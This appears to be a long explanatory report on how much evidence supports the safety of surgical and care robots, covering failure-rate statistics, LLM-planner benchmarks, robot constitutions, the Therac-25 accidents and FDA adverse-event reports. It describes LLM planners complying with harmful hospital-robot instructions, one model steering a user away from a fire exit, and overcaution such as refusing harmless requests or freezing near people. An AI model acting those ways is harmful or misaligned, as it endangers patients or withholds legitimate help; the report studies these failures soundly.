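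Qin and colleagues still list recovery from failures and compensation for movement among the main obstacles to clinical use. Trials on volunteers who lie still do not test either very well. A patient may cough, swallow or pull away halfway through a scan, and a carotid robot has to respond while its probe is pressed against the patient's neck.

Even in ultrasound, safety limits how much data researchers can collect from people. *RAG-RUSS* (2026), another carotid project, describes collecting every training scan directly from volunteers as impractical for safety reasons. The researchers instead recorded three-dimensional images of 32 healthy people and moved a virtual probe through the images. This produced many scanning paths, but they all came from the anatomy of those 32 people.

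### What eight successes can show

If a robot fails on a fraction p of organs and each organ is an independent trial, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails half the time will almost never succeed eight times in a row, so eight successes are good evidence against a failure rate of 50%. They are weaker evidence against a rate of 20%, because a robot that fails that often still has about a one in six chance of eight straight successes.

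Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would produce the observed run of successes only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. For the eight gallbladders it is 31%.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
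| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 31% bound is the highest failure rate at which eight successes out of eight would not be very surprising, rather than an estimate of the actual rate. SRT-H may fail on far fewer such organs, and the eight successes certainly make it more likely that the robot is good.

Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, according to Hansen and colleagues. If robots did all of these operations, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 750 failures a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is roughly 70 times the number of organs used to train and test SRT-H.

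Even a robot that meets the permitted failure rate may not pass such a test. If its true failure rate were one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it would have a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the team would need about 4,700 trials in total to reach the same bound.

The rabbit experiment shows that the result also depends on what counts as a failure. If the aborted handover counts, there was one failure in four attempts and the upper bound is 75%. If only the learned controller's performance once it has control counts, there were no failures in three attempts and the bound is 63%. Researchers should decide which to report before the trials begin, because it is tempting afterwards to exclude a failure that has a good explanation.

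The trials also have to be independent. UltraDP was trained on about 460,000 pairs of observations and movements, but they all come from 21 people, and neighbouring pairs from one scan are almost identical. Testing another person is more useful for estimating how often a scan fails on a new patient than recording another thousand images of the same neck. STAR's stitches are not independent either. If a pig's bowel is unusually thin, every stitch in that animal is harder, so many stitches in four pigs are weaker evidence than one stitch in each of many pigs.

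Finally, the bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of organs for unusual anatomy. Suppose the eight test organs were screened the same way and the robot would fail on every excluded organ. Its failure rate across all organs could then be as high as 10% + (90% × 31%), or about 38%. Another 3,000 successful tests on screened organs would reduce the 31% almost to zero, but the 10% would remain. Those tests would also provide no information about bleeding.

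### Seventeen steps in a row

Long procedures make high reliability harder to achieve. If each of SRT-H's 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 17 only about 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷) and fail on about one organ in six. It would still have a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight test organs, so the experiment's eight successes don't rule out a failure rate that high.

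To fail on fewer than one organ in 1,000, the robot would have to fail, on average, less than once in about 17,000 attempts at a step. The steps may not be independent. If failures cluster in a few difficult organs, the robot would complete more than 84% of procedures with the same average success rate per step, but the risk for patients with difficult anatomy would be far higher than the average.

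Counting steps instead of organs does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate for the whole procedure. Eight organs with 17 steps each give 136 successful steps, and the formula then puts the upper bound for a single step at 2.2%. A 2.2% risk at each of 17 steps gives a 31% risk for the whole procedure, the same as before.

Counting steps can still help designers find the weak ones. If most corrections occur while the robot places the third clip, they know where to collect more demonstrations. They can also record how close each attempt came to causing harm. In the rabbits, the instruments strayed at most 0.84 mm from their pivot point, against a limit of 5 mm for stopping the robot. This margin is more informative than a simple pass, although three short operations cannot show how far the instruments could stray at worst.

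### When the controller changes

A team that has tested one version of a controller will usually want to improve it. The statistical problem this creates arises in the laboratory, long before regulators' rules for updates to approved devices apply.

Suppose a controller succeeds on eight organs, the developers retrain it on new data, and the new version succeeds on eight more. Sixteen successes would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 17%, but only if both versions have the same failure rate. Retraining can change every parameter in the model, so the developers cannot assume this. If the versions are unrelated, the bound for the new one is still 31%.

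Before the live operations, for example, Yee and colleagues ran the chosen design on a rabbit cadaver in 15 sessions, with about 18 minutes of learned control and no violations. They then trained the controller for live rabbits from scratch, on different data. They had also replaced the cutter with an instrument that uses electric current, which the new controller had to learn to switch on. The cadaver sessions are therefore evidence that the method can produce a good controller, but weaker evidence about the controller that operated on live animals.

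Changing a setting can also weaken earlier evidence. The controller in this experiment predicts a series of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts again. In the simulator, reducing the number it carried out from three to one, with the same model, raised the share of runs with a violation from 19% to 69%. Anyone reusing old test results needs to know that such settings, as well as the model, have stayed the same.

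### Can other evidence replace some of the trials?

A developer could fairly object to treating eight trials as the only evidence. The robot's arms may have been in use for years, the previous version may have worked well, and a simulator can run thousands of operations overnight.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to include earlier evidence. Suppose that evidence counts as much as 2,000 real trials without a failure. Another 1,000 real trials without a failure would bring the total to 3,000 and the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 1,000. If the earlier evidence consists of simulations and each simulated operation counts as a tenth of a real one, it would take 20,000 simulations to equal 2,000 real trials.

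The calculation is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that a simulated operation is worth a tenth of a real one. If it is worth only a hundredth, the 20,000 simulations count as 200 trials and the team still needs about 2,800 more. Developers should justify the figure by comparing simulated operations with real ones, and set it before they know whether it will help them.

In the rabbit project, the chosen design had violations in 19% of simulated runs but in none of the cadaver sessions, so the simulator may have exaggerated that danger. It was more useful for revealing a weakness in the software that recognises surgical phases. When the controller had to rely on that software in simulation, its success rate fell from 81% to 25%, and the software later also failed on the cadaver and in the live animals. The simulator seems better suited to comparing designs and finding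 weaknesses than to predicting how often the real robot will fail.

A simulator also cannot reveal a type of failure that its builders left out. If it doesn't model bleeding, a million simulated operations provide no evidence about bleeding. Real tests can expose such gaps, but 15 sessions without a surprise are still compatible with a type of failure that is missing from the simulator and occurs in up to 18% of sessions. A designer who wants to rely on simulation for very rare failures therefore needs many real trials to check the simulator.

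Earlier evidence is most convincing when it concerns a part that hasn't changed. If a mechanical clutch has limited force correctly in thousands of operations, that record should still count after the controller is retrained, because retraining doesn't alter the clutch. The exception is when the new controller uses the clutch very differently, such as by pressing against it continuously.

An independent safeguard can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in fewer than one operation in 100, and a monitor misses fewer than one in ten of these errors. Harm would occur in fewer than one operation in 1,000. Developers would need about 300 operations without a dangerous error to support the first claim, and the monitor would have to catch 29 errors in a row to support the second. Developers can produce those errors deliberately on artificial or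 ex vivo tissue.

This approach requires about 2,700 fewer trials, although the combined claim is somewhat less certain because either half could be wrong. The deliberate errors must also resemble those the controller would make by itself, and the monitor must catch them as reliably in a patient as on the bench. If blood on the lens causes the controller to make errors and also keeps the monitor from detecting them, the monitor may miss nearly all of the errors that matter, and the one-in-ten figure no longer applies.

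## Simulated tests of robots controlled by language models

Researchers can test a language-model planner far more often than a surgical robot, because the plan is text and a computer can simulate the robot and the patient. One test of planners for a hospital robot collected 19,440 responses without using any organs or animals. But the plan is only one step between an instruction and an injury, so these tests measure what a planner tends to do, not how often the whole robot would hurt someone.

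### The robotic health attendant benchmark

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) studies what happens when someone gives a hospital robot a harmful instruction. The "health attendant" is a mobile robot that has an arm and helps in a patient's room. The benchmark has 270 instructions, 30 in each of nine categories of prohibited behaviour.

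| Category | Harmful behaviour in general terms |
|---|---|
| Delayed emergency response | Disregarding an alarm or an urgent need |
| Discriminatory care | Withholding help because of who the patient is |
| Inappropriate contact or abuse | Handling a patient roughly |
| Misdiagnosis and malpractice | Giving the wrong treatment |
| Privacy violation | Revealing a patient's records |
| Disruption of the hospital | Damaging safety equipment |
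| Obstruction or harassment of staff | Keeping a nurse from a patient |
| Theft | Taking medical supplies |
| Unauthorised use of devices | Changing the settings of medical equipment |

Nakao and Takemoto adapted an existing list of harmful uses of language models. They removed anything a robot could not physically do, such as political lobbying, and added medical categories. GPT-4.1 then wrote the instructions, using only objects in the simulated room and actions available to the robot. It refused to write them for three categories, so the researchers used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for those. They reworded any instructions that sounded unnatural. GPT-5 then compared all 270 instructions with the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics and judged that each violated at least one.

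In each trial, the model under test received a description of the room, which contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and equipment. It also received a list of 11 robot skills, such as moving to a location or picking up an object. It then received one harmful instruction, which it could refuse or answer with a command. A program acknowledged each command as if the robot had carried it out, but nothing moved, even in simulation. GPT-5.4 read the record and decided whether the response violated any of the ethical principles.

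### How often the models complied

The violation rate is the share of responses that GPT-5.4 judged to violate a principle. It averaged 54.4% across 72 models, ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, and exceeded 50% for 37 of them.

The average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models, which users reach through the developer's service.

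| Model family | Type | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Proprietary | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Proprietary | 28.0% |
| GPT | Proprietary | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 64.4% |
| Llama | Open-weight | 80.7% |

Newer models generally had lower rates, and so did larger open-weight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%. When Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size and release date, the differences between open-weight families almost disappeared, though they could compare only four families.

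The gap between the two types is a practical problem for hospitals. Privacy rules can make it hard to send patient information to an outside company, so a hospital may need to run a model on its own computers, which it can do only with open-weight models.

Medical training doesn't reliably lower a model's violation rate. The researchers compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, and only seven of the medical models had a lower rate.

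Most model families were more likely to comply with instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a device than with instructions to steal or destroy something. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the intent behind theft and destruction is easier to recognise from the wording of the instruction. Changing a ventilator setting might be proper if a doctor requests it but dangerous if a visitor does, so the planner would need information about who is speaking and what that person is allowed to authorise.

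### Refusals and reminders

A model that refused every instruction would have a violation rate of zero but be useless. The researchers therefore rewrote each harmful instruction as a similar but harmless one. On average, the models refused 11.9% of these. Across all 72 models, those with low violation rates did not refuse harmless instructions more often, so general caution does not explain their scores. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions with lower violation rates tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions.

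The researchers also tested a defence called Self-Reminder, which adds sentences before and after the instruction telling the model to be responsible. In the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, it reduced the average rate from 90.1% to 84.6%. The best of the 17 still violated a principle in 71.9% of its responses. With the defence, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%. A checklist item that requires a prompt telling the model to act responsibly would therefore provide little protection, and it could make some robots useless.

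### How far to trust the scores

Nakao and Takemoto acknowledge that they used one language model as judge and mostly GPT models to write, check and grade the instructions, so those models may share biases. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also among the 72 models tested, so it graded its own responses. The GPT family still did worse than Claude and Gemini, so any bias in its favour was not enough to put it first.

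The two researchers checked 45 of the judge's decisions and found them broadly consistent with their own. Even if they agreed with all 45, the formula used for the eight gallbladders gives an upper bound of about 6% on the judge's error rate. An error rate that high would hardly affect the gap between 23.7% and 72.8%, but it is as large as the lowest violation rate in the study.

The researchers also list the simulated environment as a limitation, because delays, camera images and live feedback could change how a model responds. They did not test deliberate attempts to trick the models. For most models, they turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and this may have made some scores worse than they would be in real use. They warn that these results are not enough to consider even the models with the lowest rates safe for autonomous work with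 patients.

### Navigation and the burning building

A planner can also make a dangerous choice when the user means no harm. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six navigation-related tasks, running each 100 times per model. Some tasks provided complete information about the surroundings, some left part of it out, and some involved following directions or escaping danger.

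| Information | Task | Selected success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Draw a route on a text map with every obstacle marked | GPT-5: 100% on all three maps; GPT-4o: 80% on the easiest, 0% on the others |
| Incomplete | Plan a route across a map with unknown squares | Harder map: GPT-5 93%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56% |
| Incomplete | Work out from five video frames which way the camera turned | 37% to 64% across 12 models |
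| Incomplete | Choose the missing frame from two candidates | 10% to 92% across 12 models |
| Safety-relevant | Track which way a person faces after several turns | Hardest version: Gemini 2.5 Flash 100%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 42% |
| Safety-relevant | Choose a direction in a burning building | Harder version: 46% to 100% across five models |

On the harder map with unknown squares, every route to the goal crossed at least one of them. A model was marked correct if it either treated these squares as passable and drew a route, or treated them as blocked and reported that no route existed. GPT-5 usually gave one of these answers, but some of its failures involved diagonal moves, which the instructions prohibited.

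The fire task had the most alarming result. In the easier version, the models only had to choose the direction of the emergency exit, and all five did so every time. The harder version added that the user had important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the exit in only 67 of 100 runs. In 32 runs it sent the user towards the materials, and in one it chose a server room that was not mentioned in the scenario. The same model had a perfect score on the hardest direction-tracking task, so it could evidently keep track of directions.

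The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit in all 100 runs, so a hospital that replaced it with the newer version could have made this behaviour worse, and the old test results would not have shown this. Retraining a surgical controller could also make its behaviour worse in ways that earlier test results would not show.

All 100 runs used the same prompt, so the 67% measures how consistently the model responded to one description of one fire. A prompt about a patient's medicines instead of a thesis might produce a very different figure. The model also answered multiple-choice questions rather than controlling a robot. The results reveal a weakness that designers should investigate, but they can't be used to estimate how often a hospital robot would lead people away from an exit.

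### Written rules for robots

One possible remedy is to give the planner written rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated sets of rules, which they call constitutions, and tested them on a benchmark named ASIMOV. The method has four steps:

1. A model looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and suggests a hazard to add, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator adds it.
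2. The model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
3. Software combines the rules from many scenes, leaving out those that repeat or conflict with others.
4. A model looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule. It can repeat this step many times.

Surgery illustrates the fourth step. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. Taken literally, it would stop a robot from making the first cut in a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which permits the operation, but the robot must then judge which course of action does the least harm.

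The benchmark presents a situation and an instruction, and the model has to decide whether the instruction is undesirable or breaks the rules. Some situations come from injury reports by emergency departments at about 100 US hospitals. The score, called alignment, is the percentage of answers that match human judgements. In an adversarial version, the prompt instructed the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

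| Rules | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 1,860 | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, was mainly due to results in the adversarial version. In normal use, the 128 rules scored only about four points higher than no rules at all, and the model without rules answered a slightly different question. Detailed rules helped more against an adversarial prompt, probably because they left less to the model's moral judgment. But the rules run to nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, which makes them hard for a hospital to review. Amending rules does not always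 help, since it lowered the scores of Asimov's laws.

Sermanet and colleagues say that no perfect constitution exists, because nobody can foresee every situation. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because of a rule protecting fragile items. They also do not recommend a universal set of rules, noting that a factory might want robots to freeze whenever people are nearby, while a hospital may need robots to work close to people. A rule that makes a factory safer could therefore stop a hospital robot from doing its job.

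### Newer versions and newer models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of ASIMOV, which uses text, images and video and covers robots' physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did much worse when they were given a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Every picture contained at least one forbidden object, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary scenes. Still, a model that can describe a danger in words may fail to act on it. More reasoning time generally reduced the violations, although a robot that has to react quickly may not have that time.

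A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it measures whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the company's newest model for directing robots. The company's own account, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), describes the model as the company's safest and reports that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near.

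The health attendant benchmark started afresh with each instruction, but a robot on a ward would have to follow its rules through a whole shift. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested four smaller models in sessions of 100 commands for a humanoid robot, with invented sensor readings. One of the five rules limited the robot to 30% of its maximum speed if a person was within a metre. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had few or no full violations, but GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 in one session. When the researchers replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 to 7.2 violations per session. How a robot's software manages the conversation can therefore affect safety even if the model and the rules stay the same.

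Bajrami and colleagues point out that ordinary code can easily enforce numerical limits like these. They used the limits as a minimum test before moving on to rules that are harder to program, such as never handing someone a tool blade-first.

The most recent models still have trouble with hazards of that kind. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 tasks with a simulated robot arm and 13 with a real one. In one task, the robot has to move a cup to a coaster and a laptop is in the way. In another, a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The share of runs that ended in harm, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The highest figure equals ten out of 13, so it probably comes from the tasks with the real arm and is uncertain because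 there were so few of them.

In the physical tests, some models also became too cautious to do the job when a real person was present, although they had handled similar scenes in simulation. This would be a serious fault in a care robot, which works beside people nearly all the time.

Zhu and colleagues then added safety gates that check the task and each action against camera images. Harm fell for all six models, and four planners caused no harm with the real robot. But 13 runs without harm would still be compatible with a harm rate of up to 21%.

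### From a bad plan to an injury

For a harmful instruction to injure a patient, someone must give it, the planner must accept it, the robot must be able to carry it out, and the safeguards must fail. Suppose a ward robot receives 10,000 instructions, ten of them harmful. A planner with the benchmark's average violation rate would accept about five of the ten, and the safest model would probably accept one or none. If other safeguards stopped nine in ten of the accepted instructions, the average planner would cause harm about once in 20,000 instructions. At the average refusal rate, it would also refuse nearly 1,200 of the 9,990 legitimate requests, and some of those refusals could harm patients too.

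The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the real one would vary between types of harm. A force limit might stop a robot from shoving a patient, but if the robot ignores an alarm, there is no movement for a force limit or safety filter to block. Delayed emergency response was one of the categories in which models complied most often, so the safeguards could be weakest against the harms the planner is least likely to refuse.

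Simulators that include movement also have gaps. Feng and colleagues note that resetting a simulated episode does not demonstrate physical recovery. If a robot drops a patient's drink, a simulator can restart with a full glass, but a real spill would leave the floor wet. Counting completed tasks can also hide unsafe behavior. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulated tests in which controllers with success rates above 90% still acted unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes.

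Developers do not treat good scores as clearance for medical use. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because it does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

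A hospital could reasonably require a planner to pass tests like these before using it near patients. To work out the remaining risk, the hospital would also need to know how often people give such robots harmful instructions and how often the safeguards block them. Those figures can only come from robots in use.

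## Accident reports and records from robots in use

Most records of medical machines in use are short reports in regulators' databases, which can show that something went wrong but rarely why. Occasionally somebody investigates an accident closely enough to establish the cause. The best-known example in medicine involves the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL).

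The Therac-25's software moved equipment into place and controlled the beam while the operator sat outside the treatment room, though people don't usually call the machine a robot. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) pieces together its history from lawsuits, letters and government records. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients are known to have received massive radiation overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987.

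### One overdose, step by step

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. The beam hit a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then evened them out and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, says the basic hazard of such machines is a turntable in the wrong position, which leaves the patient without the filter's protection.

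On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads of electrons to his upper back.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. The software began setting up the machine for X-rays, which included adjusting a group of magnets for about eight seconds.
2. She reached the bottom line of the form, and the software recorded that she had finished entering data.
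3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line, all within the eight seconds. The software checked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet, so it missed this one and kept the beam settings for X-rays.
4. A separate part of the program did register the change, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The strong beam now had no target or filter in its path. The software had no check for a mismatch between the beam and the turntable.
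5. The screen displayed "beam ready" and the operator switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose detector.
6. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator did not know this because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged.

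Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times what the doctors had prescribed. The man died of complications five months later.

This fault is a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two tasks that run at once. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and the hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator corrected the same mistake for another patient, who died three weeks after the treatment.

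The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54, which depended on how fast she edited the form. An engineer running a list of test cases at an ordinary pace would have found nothing wrong, and the risk grew as operators became more practised.

### The missing interlock and the reused code

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but it had never injured anyone. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to unusual ways of editing the form, which triggered the same software error. According to Leveson and Turner, independent circuits in the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

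AECL built the Therac-25's software partly from code written for the Therac-6 and Therac-20, but chose not to duplicate all of the older machines' hardware protection and relied on software checks instead. The reused code had a long record of harmless use, partly because of the protective circuits that AECL left out. Similarly, if a robot controller has never injured anyone on an arm with a mechanical force limit, that record is only weak evidence that the controller would be safe on an arm without one.

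AECL's own hazard analysis could not have revealed the problem, because its 1983 fault tree left out software errors. AECL still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Leveson notes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before the first overdose, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

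Earlier accidents could have prompted a proper investigation. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer. In January 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a striped burn on a patient's hip. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

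In April 1986, after the Tyler accidents, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. Another patient in Yakima received an overdose the following January. The final plan for correcting the machine had more than 20 changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors.

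The checklist item "Do not use the cursor key" is useful, but it blocks only one route to an overdose. A circuit that independently blocks an unsafe beam also protects against software faults that nobody has found yet. Designers need to confirm that the circuit is really independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

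### Fourteen years of reports on robotic surgery

The FDA keeps MAUDE, a public database of reports about medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used language-processing software to analyse MAUDE's reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The 10,624 reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Surgeons performed an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period.

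*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still describes this as the most comprehensive data on such events. It gives the following faults as the most common. The numbers of reports are calculated from the percentages.

| Fault | Share of reports | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient | 14.7% | 1,560 |
| Electricity arced from an instrument | 10.5% | 1,120 |
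| An instrument activated when nobody intended it | 8.6% | 910 |
| System or software error | 5.0% | 530 |
| Problem with the video or images | 2.6% | 280 |

From 2007 onwards, the rate of reported injuries and deaths was fairly steady, at about 83 per 100,000 operations, or one in 1,200. Adverse events were 2.2 times as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. We can't tell from this comparison whether the robot is less well suited to those operations or whether they are more dangerous with any technique.

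In about one report in ten, the surgical team had to interrupt the operation. They converted 7.3% of reported cases to a technique without the robot, restarted the system in 3.1% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. These figures add up to more than one in ten, so some cases must fall into more than one group. Converting an operation requires a surgeon who is present, alert and practised in the other technique. If surgeons lost that practice because a robot was more autonomous, the same fault could do more harm.

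Hardware failures also made up most of the events in a later set of reports. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, examined 521 reports on robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. Of the 546 events described, 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during surgery.

But hardware failures are probably easier to notice and report than errors in a robot's reasoning. Everyone in the room can see a broken instrument. If a misaligned scan makes a bone-milling robot cut a few millimetres from the planned position, the surgeon may see only a slightly imperfect fit. So the high share of hardware failures doesn't show that reasoning errors are rare.

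### AI in the operating room: the TruDi reports

Newer reports involve devices that use machine learning, although the most widely discussed device, the TruDi Navigation System, is not a robot. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations, but the surgeon holds and moves the instruments. The medical device company Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system's software would use machine learning.

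According to a Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. In one case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull, and in two others patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

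None of this establishes that the AI caused an injury. The reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA warns that they often lack detail and are not enough on their own to determine who or what was to blame. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify their claims. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

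The increase looks alarming. Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, while 100 in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on three things:

expected reports = number of uses × chance of an event per use × chance that someone reports it

If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and were three times as likely to report a problem when they had one, reports would rise ninefold even if the risk to each patient stayed the same. The same rise with no change in use or reporting rates would mean that each operation had become nine times as likely to go wrong. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the number of operations and an estimate of how many problems go unreported.

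Even if TruDi became more dangerous, the machine learning might not be the reason. Acclarent described its AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points. An instrument could also appear in the wrong place because the scan was badly aligned with the patient, which can happen without machine learning. An investigator would need to know which software version was running, whether the surgeon was using the AI features, and where the system showed the instrument at the moment of injury.

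Reports on other AI devices raise the same difficulty. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's implantable heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. The company may well be right, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion without the underlying records.

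Recalls are firmer evidence than individual reports because they normally follow a decision that a product needs correcting. In a research letter published in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Tuoi Tre News reports that 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The letter covers AI devices in general, so it does not give a recall rate for robots. Its findings suggest that some faults emerge only once hospitals begin using a device.

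### What a robot needs to record

The Therac-25 kept limited records because its computer had little memory. Hager found the cause because the operator remembered exactly what she had typed. An autonomous robot may have no operator who can describe its last few actions, so investigators will depend much more on its log.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes fitting robots with an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It illustrates the recorder's use with a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to call for help. A neighbour finds her later, while the robot is wandering around the flat.

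In the story, investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and a cleaner, then read the black box. The log contains no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, including around the time Rose fell, and that its camera and navigation sensor data contained errors. The robot had also asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the request. The cleaner says she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant, which has almost certainly damaged its sensors.

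The investigators then use why-because analysis, in which they test each possible cause by asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped because it also sent its signal through the hub. Undamaged sensors would not have helped either, because the robot still needed the hub to raise the alarm. The safeguards looked separate but all depended on one connection, so the first recommendation is a backup means of communication, such as a mobile phone link.

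Each kind of data in the log helps to answer a different question.

| Recorded data | Question for investigators | Use in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and camera images | Did the robot have correct information? | Was blood covering the lens? |
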